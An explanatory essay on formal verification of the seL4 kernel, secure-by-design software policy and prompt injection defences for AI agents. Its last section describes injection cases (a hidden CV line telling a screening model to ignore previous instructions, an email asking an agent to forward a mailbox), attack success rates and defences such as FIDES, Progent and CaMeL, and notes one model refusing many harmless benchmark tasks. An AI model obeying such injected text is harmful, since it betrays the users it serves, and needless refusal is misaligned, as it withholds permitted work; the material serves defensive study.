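- About 340 lines of assembly are correct. They mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, along with a similar store of recently used address translations.
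- The boot code puts the kernel into a correct starting state. This code accounts for the 1,200 lines of C that separate the 8,700 in the kernel from the 7,500 that the team verified in 2009.
- Devices that write to memory directly, as many network cards do, don't overwrite the kernel. The drivers for such devices therefore need verification of their own.
- The team has correctly identified every condition under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. Isabelle checked each condition on the list, but it couldn't check that the list was complete.

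Isabelle could also contain an error, but the part that checks proofs is small, and a separate program can repeat the check. The Foundation considers the assumptions about the machine much more likely to cause trouble.

In *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) compare such lists to the fine print of an insurance policy. One of their examples is row-hammer, an attack that changes a memory cell without writing to it, by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The owner of a machine running seL4 would lose data in a successful row-hammer attack, but the attack would not refute the integrity theorem, because the theorem concerns a model in which a cell changes only when a program writes to it.

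Timing channels fall outside the confidentiality proof for a similar reason. A cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data, and programs share it. Suppose program A fills the cache when its secret bit is 1 and does nothing when the bit is 0. Program B then times one of its own memory reads. A slow read suggests that A pushed B's data out of the cache, so the bit was probably 1. The model includes neither time nor caches, so B's view in the model is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1, and the theorem still holds. The Foundation acknowledges that its model misses channels like this one. The proof covers leaks through what the kernel stores, and engineers must address timing channels by other means.

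Modern processors add leaks that a careful modeller might not think of. Before reading item `i` of an array, a program can check that `i` is in range. Many processors predict the result of the check and fetch the item early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the item, but the fetch has already changed the cache. Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, relies on this change. Murray and van Oorschot point out that a sound proof from before that date could have concluded that out-of-range items never affect the cache.

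### Which versions have the proofs

seL4 runs on several kinds of processor, and the proofs differ between them. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the Foundation's 2026 announcements. For the RISC-V binary it relies on Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

| Version | Code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
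| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes (completed 2026) | no |
| 64-bit x86 (most PCs and servers) | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V with mixed-criticality scheduling | yes (2026) | no | no |
| Several processor cores at once | no | no | no |

Each "yes" applies to particular settings and hardware. The x86 proof, for example, leaves out the kernel's optimised route for common messages. Mixed-criticality scheduling, which matters in cars and aircraft, lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor without the less urgent ones using up its time.

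The last row of the table is a serious restriction, since nearly every phone and server now has several cores. When two cores run kernel code at the same time, their steps can interleave in a vast number of ways. The original team avoided this problem by verifying a single-core version.

New hardware features also require new proof work. Barry (2026), describing the security proofs for 64-bit Arm, explains that the contents of floating-point units and virtual processors can remain in physical registers after the kernel switches to another program. The proofs needed new techniques to handle these leftovers, which ordinary memory doesn't produce.

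### Do the proofs remove real flaws?

*Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, counts 160 bugs in the kernel's C code. Testing and student projects had found 16 of them before the C verification began in earnest, and the verification found the other 144, about one for every 52 verified lines. More testing would surely have found some of these. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

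An independent test of a different program gives better evidence that a proof keeps flaws out. CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof of the same general kind. Researchers tested it and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and looked for cases where the compiled program computed the wrong result. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes their findings from early 2011. After about six CPU-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no such errors. All the others had bugs in the middle stage of compilation, where CompCert had none. Because Csmith found errors in the other compilers, a weak test can't explain why it found none in CompCert.

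The seL4 Foundation reports no functional defects in seL4's verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own account, though its release notes give some detail. *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2025) describes a kernel crash that had been present since version 4.0.0, in a feature for running virtual machines on x86 that no proof covers. *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2024) describes another crash, caused by a null pointer in an unverified multicore version. The proof rules out this kind of flaw in the verified code.

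In 2026 flaws also turned up just outside what the proofs cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the kernel could crash on 32-bit Arm when a program asked it to clean the cache for memory that was no longer mapped. The proofs assume that the cache is managed correctly. For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited unproved code, including in verified versions, and Anthropic reported a number of the issues they fixed. The Foundation says the audit strengthened the parts of seL4 that the proofs don't cover, which fits the pattern of flaws appearing there. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had published how hard people tried to break the verified part during the search.

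### The helicopter trials

Correct kernel code is useful mainly because it lets engineers confine software they can't verify. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the programme's vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer to run on seL4, and the helicopter flew successfully.

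The engineers divided the software into compartments. Critical functions such as flight planning ran separately from the parts that communicated with the outside world, and existing software, some of it proprietary, ran inside a virtual machine with an ordinary copy of Linux. The engineers concentrated their formal analysis on the likely routes of attack. They gave the Linux compartment so few capabilities that it couldn't damage the rest even if an attacker controlled it completely.

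A team of professional attackers then received full administrator access to that Linux system, as though they had already broken in. Klein and colleagues report that the attackers couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the rest of the system. The same team had succeeded against the original versions of the programme's vehicles.

The rebuilt vehicles differed from the originals in more than the kernel, so comparing them can't show how much seL4 contributed. The attackers' starting position is more informative, because they had administrator rights inside Linux and faced little except seL4 and the way the engineers had configured it. But one team's failure in a limited trial is still only evidence from a test, and Klein and colleagues say it doesn't prove security.

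Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes another design that shows how much code this approach can confine. A box connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs several copies of Linux, each about a million lines long, and nobody has to trust any of them. When the user changes networks, a small manager program shuts down the copy that handled the first network, wipes anything it could have stored and starts a fresh one. The manager has about 2,000 lines of C and is the only program above the kernel that engineers need to verify.

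### What the proof cost

Published figures for the effort of proving seL4 correct range from 11 to 25 person-years because they count different things. The main paper gives about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries and 11 on the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took another 30 person-months. Klein's total of about 25 person-years also includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, and he attributes about 12 to the kernel proof. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 27 for each verified line of C, and later additions have brought it to more than 600,000.

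Klein estimates that the verification cost $700 per line of code if all 25 person-years count, and under $350 if only the 12 do. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, give $362 for the correctness proof plus $78 for the security proofs, and expect a similar project to cost around $200 per line. Half of them worked for General Dynamics, which planned to sell products based on seL4, so the forecast may be optimistic. An industry rule of thumb puts high-level security certification, which gives weaker assurance, at $1,000 per line.

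Klein and colleagues estimate that the verified kernel cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering would have. At $362 a line, a proof for a million-line system would cost $362 million even if effort grew only in proportion to size. Klein thought full proofs for systems of several million lines were infeasible when he wrote.

Changes to seL4 require extra work on the proof, and the size of a change is a poor guide to how much. When the team added a simple new kernel call, the code took a day and the proof less than a week. Another change touched under 5% of the code but broke invariants on which much of the proof depended, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A Rust compiler can recheck edited code within minutes, whereas people have had to write most of the new argument for seL4 themselves.

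### AI systems that write proofs

AI could reduce the effort of proving software correct, and the work suits it unusually well. Isabelle checks every step of a proof and rejects any invalid one, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it. If the model wrote an ordinary program instead, somebody would have to find out whether it was right.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at a systems conference in 2026, describes one such tool. Its developers trained a language model on points in proofs, each paired with the step that came next. The model suggests steps, and conventional tools repair those that Isabelle rejects, rank the results and prove small goals. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, far more than earlier methods based on language models.

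This doesn't mean that the tool could have done 77.6% of the original work. People had already stated the theorems in the benchmark, and on seL4 much of the difficulty lay in finding the right invariants. The theorems it missed may also be the ones that took people longest. The seL4 proofs have been public since 2014, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

Still, such tools look well suited to repairing a proof after a small change to the code, since most of the statements already exist. A model can also help write a specification, but Isabelle can't check whether the specification describes what people wanted.

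### Why this kernel was provable

The kernel's small size was necessary for the proof but not enough. The proof engineers and kernel developers worked together, and the developers changed the design whenever the proof became too difficult. They disabled interrupts during almost all kernel operations so that nothing could interrupt an operation partway through. They moved decisions about who gets memory out of the kernel, so only the allocation mechanism had to be verified there. They also avoided parts of C, including `goto`, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable. Most existing software uses such features freely, so much of it would have to be rewritten before it could be verified this way.

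The first stage of the proof also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of all these changes concerned errors in the design or its algorithms. The result is hard to understand, too. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

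But the team could write the specification down, because a kernel has a limited set of operations and its designers decide what each one should do. They left the hardest question, which permissions to grant, to the builder of each system, and seL4 enforces whatever the builder chooses. If the helicopter's engineers had given the Linux compartment write access to the flight-planning software, seL4 would have let the attackers use that access, and every theorem would still have been true. Anyone who wants a proof about an AI system's behaviour in the world would have to specify which outcomes are acceptable, which seL4's designers did not have to do.

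## Government policy on secure-by-design software

Parameterised queries, seL4 and Rust were all available by 2015, but few rules required software manufacturers to use such methods, and many manufacturers didn't. From 2023 the US government tried to get more of them to do so, mostly by persuasion.

The policy rests on the view that software manufacturers, rather than their customers, should do the work of preventing flaws. If a thousand hospitals run the same records system and its code contains a buffer overflow, the hospitals can't repair the code. Each has to wait for a patch and install it, then do the same for the next overflow. The manufacturer could have prevented these overflows by writing that part of the system once in a safe language. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, published in March 2023, made this view a general principle. The White House (2024)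 later described it as shifting responsibility from individuals and small businesses to large organisations, such as technology companies and the federal government.

### From principles to named flaws

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, launched its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023. The campaign's three principles are taking ownership of customers' security outcomes, embracing "radical transparency" and leading from the top of the company. A firm could claim to follow all three without changing its code. CISA's later requests were more useful because they named particular classes of flaw and the methods that eliminate them.

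CISA began a series of short alerts in late 2023. The first concerned the web pages administrators use to manage devices, according to Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*. Others covered default passwords, SQL injection and operating-system command injection. In command injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a command for the operating system, much as the login page pasted it into a query. CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) recommends a similar remedy, which is to keep the input clearly separate from the command or to call a built-in library function instead.

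Default passwords are easier to eliminate. If every camera of one model ships with the password `admin`, an attacker who knows this can log in to every camera whose owner never changed it. Giving each camera its own random password at the factory leaves no shared password for the attacker to learn.

In *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (December 2023), CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from four other countries asked each software manufacturer to publish a plan for eliminating memory-safety flaws from its products. The plan should have dated phases and give the date after which the firm will write new code only in a memory-safe language. It should also cover staff training and the C and C++ libraries the products depend on. The agencies wanted the chief executive or another business executive to sign the plan, because they considered memory safety a matter of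 business strategy.

The agencies advised firms to start with new and smaller projects, and to prioritize security-critical code once a team had the skills. For old programs that a team can't rewrite, they suggested a wrapper, a program in a safe language that checks every input first. A wrapper around the C program with the eight-byte `name` would reject any name longer than seven characters, since C needs the last byte for the end marker. Checking lengths would stop this overflow but not a use-after-free, which can happen even when every input has a legal length, so the wrapper is only a mitigation for the old program as a whole.

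The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director followed in February 2024 with the report *Back to the Building Blocks*. It recommended memory-safe languages first, with memory-safe hardware and formal methods as complements. It described testing as "a necessary but insufficient step", as quoted in OODA Loop's *For the Cybersecurity Community*. The report also covered measuring software security, which the White House's *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024) calls one of the hardest open research problems.

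Buyers can't reward security they can't see, and this affects the whole policy. Two products may look identical although one contains fifty more hidden overflows. A customer can't count those overflows, but she can ask which language the developers used and how much unsafe code remains. So it is easier to check whether a class of flaws has been eliminated than whether a product is secure in general.

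CISA introduced a pledge with seven goals in May 2024. One goal was for each signer to show, within a year, that it had taken steps towards measurably reducing at least one class of vulnerability. Signers could choose the class and didn't have to eliminate it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA had originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives objected. By April 2025 the outlet counted more than 250 signers, while Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the number at about 300.

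In October 2024, in the first version of their list of bad practices, CISA and the FBI called it dangerous for existing products written in memory-unsafe languages to have no published memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. Their January 2025 revision recommended publishing the roadmap by the end of 2025 and exempted products whose support ends before 2030. The roadmap had to cover priority components, such as network-facing code, and lead to a significant reduction in memory flaws.

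### Which requests were binding

None of these requests was binding on manufacturers. CISA and the FBI wrote in the list of bad practices that it imposed no requirement. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reports that some people in the industry still saw the list as a possible basis for making manufacturers legally liable for insecure software.

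One related US rule did bind the federal government's software suppliers, at least indirectly. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, told agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers before using their products. The statement attested that the producer followed certain secure development practices. The rule covered how a firm developed software but did not require its products to be free of any class of flaw, so a producer could sign truthfully and still write its next product in C.

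OMB withdrew the rule on 23 January 2026. OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome", as quoted by MeriTalk. Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, disagreed that it was burdensome. His group's main complaint was that the statement covered too few of the practices in the underlying federal framework. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), agencies may still use the form but no longer have to, and each must now set its own policy for checking software and hardware.

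A 2021 CISA directive required civilian federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities on CISA's list of known exploited flaws by set deadlines. CISA can give orders to those agencies but not to software manufacturers in general. The government therefore required its own agencies to patch flaws but only asked their suppliers to stop producing them, which is close to the arrangement the 2023 strategy had set out to change.

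### The programme after 2024

The campaign lost its leaders in 2025. Jack Cable, one of its three senior advisers, left at the end of the Biden administration. The other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced in April that they were taking the Trump administration's resignation offer. Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, said the agency remained committed to the principles but its approach would "evolve". In May the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $491 million, or 17%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

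In June 2025, CISA and the NSA published another guide to memory-safe languages, this one focused on the difficulties of adopting them. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* calls these languages the most comprehensive mitigation for memory flaws. In August 2026, CISA again asked software producers to eliminate common classes of vulnerability and publish roadmaps for the rest.

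CISA's new four-year strategy followed in October. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, describes the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts. One of the strategy's objectives is to publish guidance on software security. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* notes that CISA has given itself 180 days to produce an implementation plan.

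Lord and Zabierek have continued this work outside government, founding a non-profit in November 2026 to measure software security and press for better incentives. Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that the flaws AI systems now find belong to the same classes that topped the lists twenty years ago. They don't object to faster patching, but they think it leaves customers bearing the cost of other people's defects and can't keep pace.

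### What became of the roadmap deadline

There appears to be no public count of how many manufacturers published a roadmap by the deadline. A count alone would not show much, because a firm can publish a plan and not follow it. The useful figures would be the share of new code that each firm writes in memory-safe languages and the number of memory flaws found per year, before and after the roadmap.

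The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes CISA's review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. In CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, 41.5% of entries belong to types that have appeared in MITRE's annual top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common types would have met MITRE's 2007 definition of "unforgivable", which means they were well documented, had an obvious route of attack and were trivial to exploit.

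The outlet concludes that the voluntary pledges underdelivered, and criticises CISA for not explaining why. The pledges may have underdelivered, but the review is a poor test of the roadmaps because it ends before the deadline and because exploited flaws often sit in code that predates the campaign. A firm that wrote all its new code in Rust from the day it signed the pledge would still have had years of old C to repair.

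### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Most of the remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then assess the risks of each product, deliver it in a secure default configuration, and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Fines for breaching the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

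The EU's Cyber Resilience Act moves responsibility to the manufacturer much more firmly than any CISA guide, but it doesn't require manufacturers to eliminate any class of flaw. Its main security requirements don't name memory safety or prescribe a type of language. They do call for mitigations, including a smaller attack surface and techniques that limit the damage from an incident. The Act's ban on exploitable vulnerabilities covers only known ones, so a camera with fifty undiscovered buffer overflows can satisfy it, and the manufacturer comes under pressure only when somebody finds one.

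The Act could still encourage safer languages indirectly, because each exploited flaw now brings reports, repairs and possibly fines. That effect will take years to measure. The security company UpGuard has examined how ready manufacturers are by checking their websites for vulnerability disclosure policies. Such a policy shows that a firm has a way to hear about its flaws, which it needs to meet the reporting duty, but not that it prevents them.

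### The case against the policy

Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Guide Helps Firms Protect Against Memory Safety Vulnerabilities* describes the NSA's advice to use memory-safe languages where possible. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, was an early critic of this advice. In a December 2022 paper for the committee that maintains the C++ standard, he objected that the NSA treated C and C++ as one language and so ignored decades of improvements in C++. He also pointed out that memory safety is only one of many kinds of safety.

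His alternative is a set of enforceable rules called profiles. A programmer switches on a profile for a piece of code, and the compiler rejects certain dangerous operations or adds checks to them. A profile for array bounds, for example, would ban raw pointer arithmetic and make the program check each index. Teams could adopt profiles one file at a time and keep their existing C++.

He has a point about the evidence, because Google's Android figures combine C with C++ and so don't show how safe carefully written modern C++ can be. But the agencies had a reasonable answer in the roadmap guide. They listed safer subsets of C and C++ among the useful mitigations, but argued that it is better for the language to guarantee correct memory use all the time than for code to get it right most of the time. Profiles could come close to such a guarantee for array bounds. Timing errors are harder to prevent,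 because the compiler has to determine how long each pointer remains valid and, unlike Rust code, ordinary C++ code doesn't specify this. The standards committee also left profiles out of the 2026 edition of C++, so for now they are mostly a proposal.

A more practical objection is that switching to memory-safe languages would take a lot of time and work. A senior White House official conceded that the migration "could become a multi-decade effort" for some companies, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Calls on Software Devs to go ‘Memory Safe’*. Fewer memory-safe languages are available for small industrial devices, and operators would need proof that the new software still meets strict timing requirements. Gates, in *More than Memory Safe for Medical Devices*, calls the White House report "largely fanciful in scope" and useful only as an aspiration.

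The agencies, however, recommended using safe languages for new code first, roughly as Google did on Android, and rewriting existing code only where the risk was highest. This weakens the objection for firms that produce a lot of new code and keep repairing the old, but much less for makers of medical devices whose software hardly changes for fifteen years.

The policy also lacks enforcement. A manufacturer that rewrites a component pays for the work itself, while much of the benefit goes to customers who avoid a breach. If those customers can't tell which product is safer, competitors can spend the same money on features instead. In response, CISA's guidance encourages buyers to ask which classes of flaws a vendor has eliminated and to write security requirements into contracts. Large customers can do that, but CISA acknowledges that consumers and small businesses still carry a disproportionate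 share of the security burden.

Firmer demands would have met resistance. Companies already complained that CISA was regulating them indirectly, and in March 2025 the software trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions" in cybersecurity. A voluntary pledge was perhaps the most the agency could get. Because the pledge was voluntary, the programme depended on a few committed officials and weakened when they left.

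### What the policy itself changed

The best results came from work that began before the Secure by Design campaign. Google's Android team started to favour memory-safe languages around 2019, four years before the campaign, and memory flaws were falling well before the pledge. The evidence in the roadmap guide also came largely from industry, including figures from Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The government learned from these firms and tried to spread their methods.

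The campaign may have succeeded with some companies. A request from eight agencies gives an engineer a good argument when she asks her manager for time to rewrite a parser. Microsoft and Google publicised their security work more after the campaign began, but that isn't evidence that they did more of it. Measuring the effect would require comparing signers with similar firms that didn't sign, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

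The results of public funding are easier to trace. The UK government put £70 million into memory-safe hardware, alongside £117 million from industry, in a programme that enabled Arm to ship a prototype CHERI processor in January 2022. DARPA paid for the helicopter trials of seL4. Both governments helped to produce or test a method that excludes flaws, whereas the pledge and the roadmaps asked firms to adopt existing methods.

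### How current AI rules compare

The main AI rules call for testing, reporting and risk management. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024), developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's NCSC and CISA published with other agencies in 2023, apply the secure-by-design approach to AI, but their advice on models relies on measures such as threat modelling, security testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

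The AI Act comes closest to naming classes of failure in Article 15. For high-risk systems, it lists data poisoning (tampering with training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), and requires measures to prevent, detect and control such attacks where appropriate. It doesn't require a model to be immune to them. Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, but a developer complies by not selling or using a system for that purpose. None of these texts requires developers to rule out a class of model failure by design, as CISA asked manufacturers to do with SQL injection. CISA could ask for this because parameterised queries already existed.

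## Prompt injection and why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is the AI failure that most resembles a classic software flaw. It happens when an AI system reads a web page or an email, for example, and treats some of the text as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent, but nobody has found a similar fix that works inside a language model. Researchers have made more progress by accepting that the model will sometimes follow injected text, and restricting what the system can do when that happens.

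### Hidden text in a CV

David C of the NCSC gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to screen applicants. The software joins the recruiter's instruction to the text of each CV and sends both to the model as one prompt:

```
Score whether this CV meets our requirements.
[the text of the CV]
```

One applicant adds a hidden line to their CV, instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This requires no access to the recruiter's system. The recruiter doesn't see the line when she opens the file, but the model receives it with everything else and may follow it.

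The vulnerable login page joined two people's text in the same way, and a parameterised query prevented this by fixing the structure first. A language model computes the next token from all the tokens in the prompt. If A is the recruiter's instruction and x is the CV, the output comes from model(A + x), and no separate parse(A) fixes the task beforehand. The recruiter also cannot keep x out of the computation, because the model has to interpret the CV to score it, whereas a database can compare a name with its records without interpreting it.

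This is the core of the argument David C published in December 2025. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully removed in the way SQL injection can be. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its special rights tricks it into using them. Programmers can normally fix this flaw, but he thinks that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

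A model could in principle learn to ignore every instruction in every CV, so the argument is not an impossibility proof. But the model's developers would have only test results as evidence that it had learned this. They would have no argument like the one for parse(T) to cover the inputs they hadn't tried.

Prompt injection also lacks a definition that software could apply. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as an email search or a web browser. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents often have to follow instructions they come across while working. An agent that reads a tool's manual should follow it. An agent summarising a bug report that depends on a second report may sensibly summarise both. The same sentence can be useful guidance from a colleague or an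 attack from a stranger, and the wording alone doesn't show who wrote it.

### How well the models resist

Many defences try to make the model itself resist injected instructions, by training it to give priority to its developer's instructions or by marking which parts of the prompt are data. Others use a second model to detect injected text. Christodorescu and colleagues object that a monitor that is right 99% of the time still leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. That 1% matters more than it would if the faults were random, because attackers search for it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences of this kind, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero.

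An attacker can also simply try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, against which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, at least one of k attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.047, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real figure for a hundred attempts is much lower, so some cases must be harder to attack than others, or later attempts must add less than earlier ones. A simple version of the first explanation fits well. Suppose that 37% of cases resist every attempt, and that in the rest each attempt has a 7.5% chance:

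| Attempts | Reported | All cases alike | 37% of cases always resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last rows of the right-hand column match by construction, so only the middle row tests the idea. Other mixtures would fit too, and the 37% may be cases that take more than a hundred attempts. Still, the pattern suggests that the single-attempt figure obscures a large group of cases in which an attacker who keeps trying nearly always succeeds, and anyone who can send an assistant one email can usually send a hundred.

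Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which an agent carries out 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. Each model was tested on 949 attacked tasks with no defence outside the model itself. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 1.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and never against OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

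These attacks came from a fixed list and weren't adapted to the model, so the results aren't comparable with the figures for repeated attempts on Opus 4.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as general robustness, since large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every leading model it covered. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in the benchmark, which may account for some of its resistance. A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. Only 2.1% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, but it completed only 28% of the tasks without any attack.

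### One email task, step by step

David C advises designers to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model and more on ordinary, deterministic software that limits what the system can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this advice into a rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build such agents. The most restrictive lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. The more flexible ones build on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the work between two models.

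Suppose Ana tells her assistant, "Summarise my last three emails about Project X and send the summary to my manager, dana@company.com." One of the three emails comes from an outsider and contains an instruction to forward the top email in her mailbox to his address. An ordinary agent reads all three emails into the same conversation as Ana's request, then decides what to do. If it follows the outsider's instruction, it calls the email tool with his address.

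In the divided design, one model, the planner, sees Ana's request and the list of tools but never the emails. It produces these steps:

```
emails  = read_emails(topic="Project X", number=3)
summary = reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to="dana@company.com", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software runs the first line and stores the emails under the name `emails`. The planner can pass that name to another tool, but it can't read the emails. The second line gives the emails to another model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader may well follow the outsider's instruction, but it can only return text. The software stores this text as `summary` without showing it to the planner either.

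FIDES, a planner from Microsoft, adds labels and a check before each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every value. One records whether the value comes only from trusted sources, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the software combines several values, the result counts as trusted only if all of them were, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Dana may read the first email, Ana, Dana and Eli the second, and anyone the third, the summary gets the label

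{Ana, Ben, Dana} ∩ {Ana, Dana, Eli} = {Ana, Dana}

It also counts as untrusted, because it derives from email. Before the third line runs, the software checks two conditions:

- The decision to send an email and the choice of recipient must both come from trusted sources. Here they come from Ana's request.
- Everyone who will receive the email must be on the body's list of permitted readers. Dana is.

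Both conditions hold, so the summary goes out. If Ana had asked to send it to Ben, the second condition would have failed, because Ben is not allowed to read the second email.

The outsider's instruction never reaches the planner, so no step in the plan forwards the mailbox. If the planner mistakenly opens the emails itself, its whole conversation and every later call it makes become untrusted. The check then refuses to send anything, which keeps Ana's mail from the outsider but also stops her summary from being sent.

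This restores much of the protection that the parameterised query gave. The planner writes the steps before any outside text arrives, just as the programmer writes the template T, and the emails only fill a slot. So for this task, the list of actions is the same whatever the emails contain. The difference is that Dana will read what fills the slot and may act on it.

### Rules that change during the task

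Labels require the agent's builders to track every value through the system. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks only the tool calls. It gives the agent a list of permitted calls, with conditions on their arguments, and ordinary software blocks every other call.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the only permitted call is a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent needs permission to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post there. Once it has the name, it may post only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule permits sending email, so the software blocks the call, and the agent finishes the summary.

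A language model writes these rules and proposes the changes, so injected text can manipulate it too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would permit any call that the old rules didn't. If so, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect at once.

The solver can detect that a change adds permissions, but it cannot determine whether the change is legitimate. Alice's to-do list and the outsider's instruction both arrive by email, and both require permissions the agent doesn't have. The guarantee therefore depends on the approver's judgement. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, but because approval was automatic, that figure largely reflects how well the rule-writing model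 handled those particular attacks. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was manageable in this test.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, has the planner write a complete Python program before it sees any outside data. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, a special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the security rules before each tool call. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended system, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which would nearly triple what a company pays for the model.

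How many tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on which of its checks are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL completed about half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its security rules as without them. Fixing the plan in advance seems to reduce task completion less than restricting where data may go.

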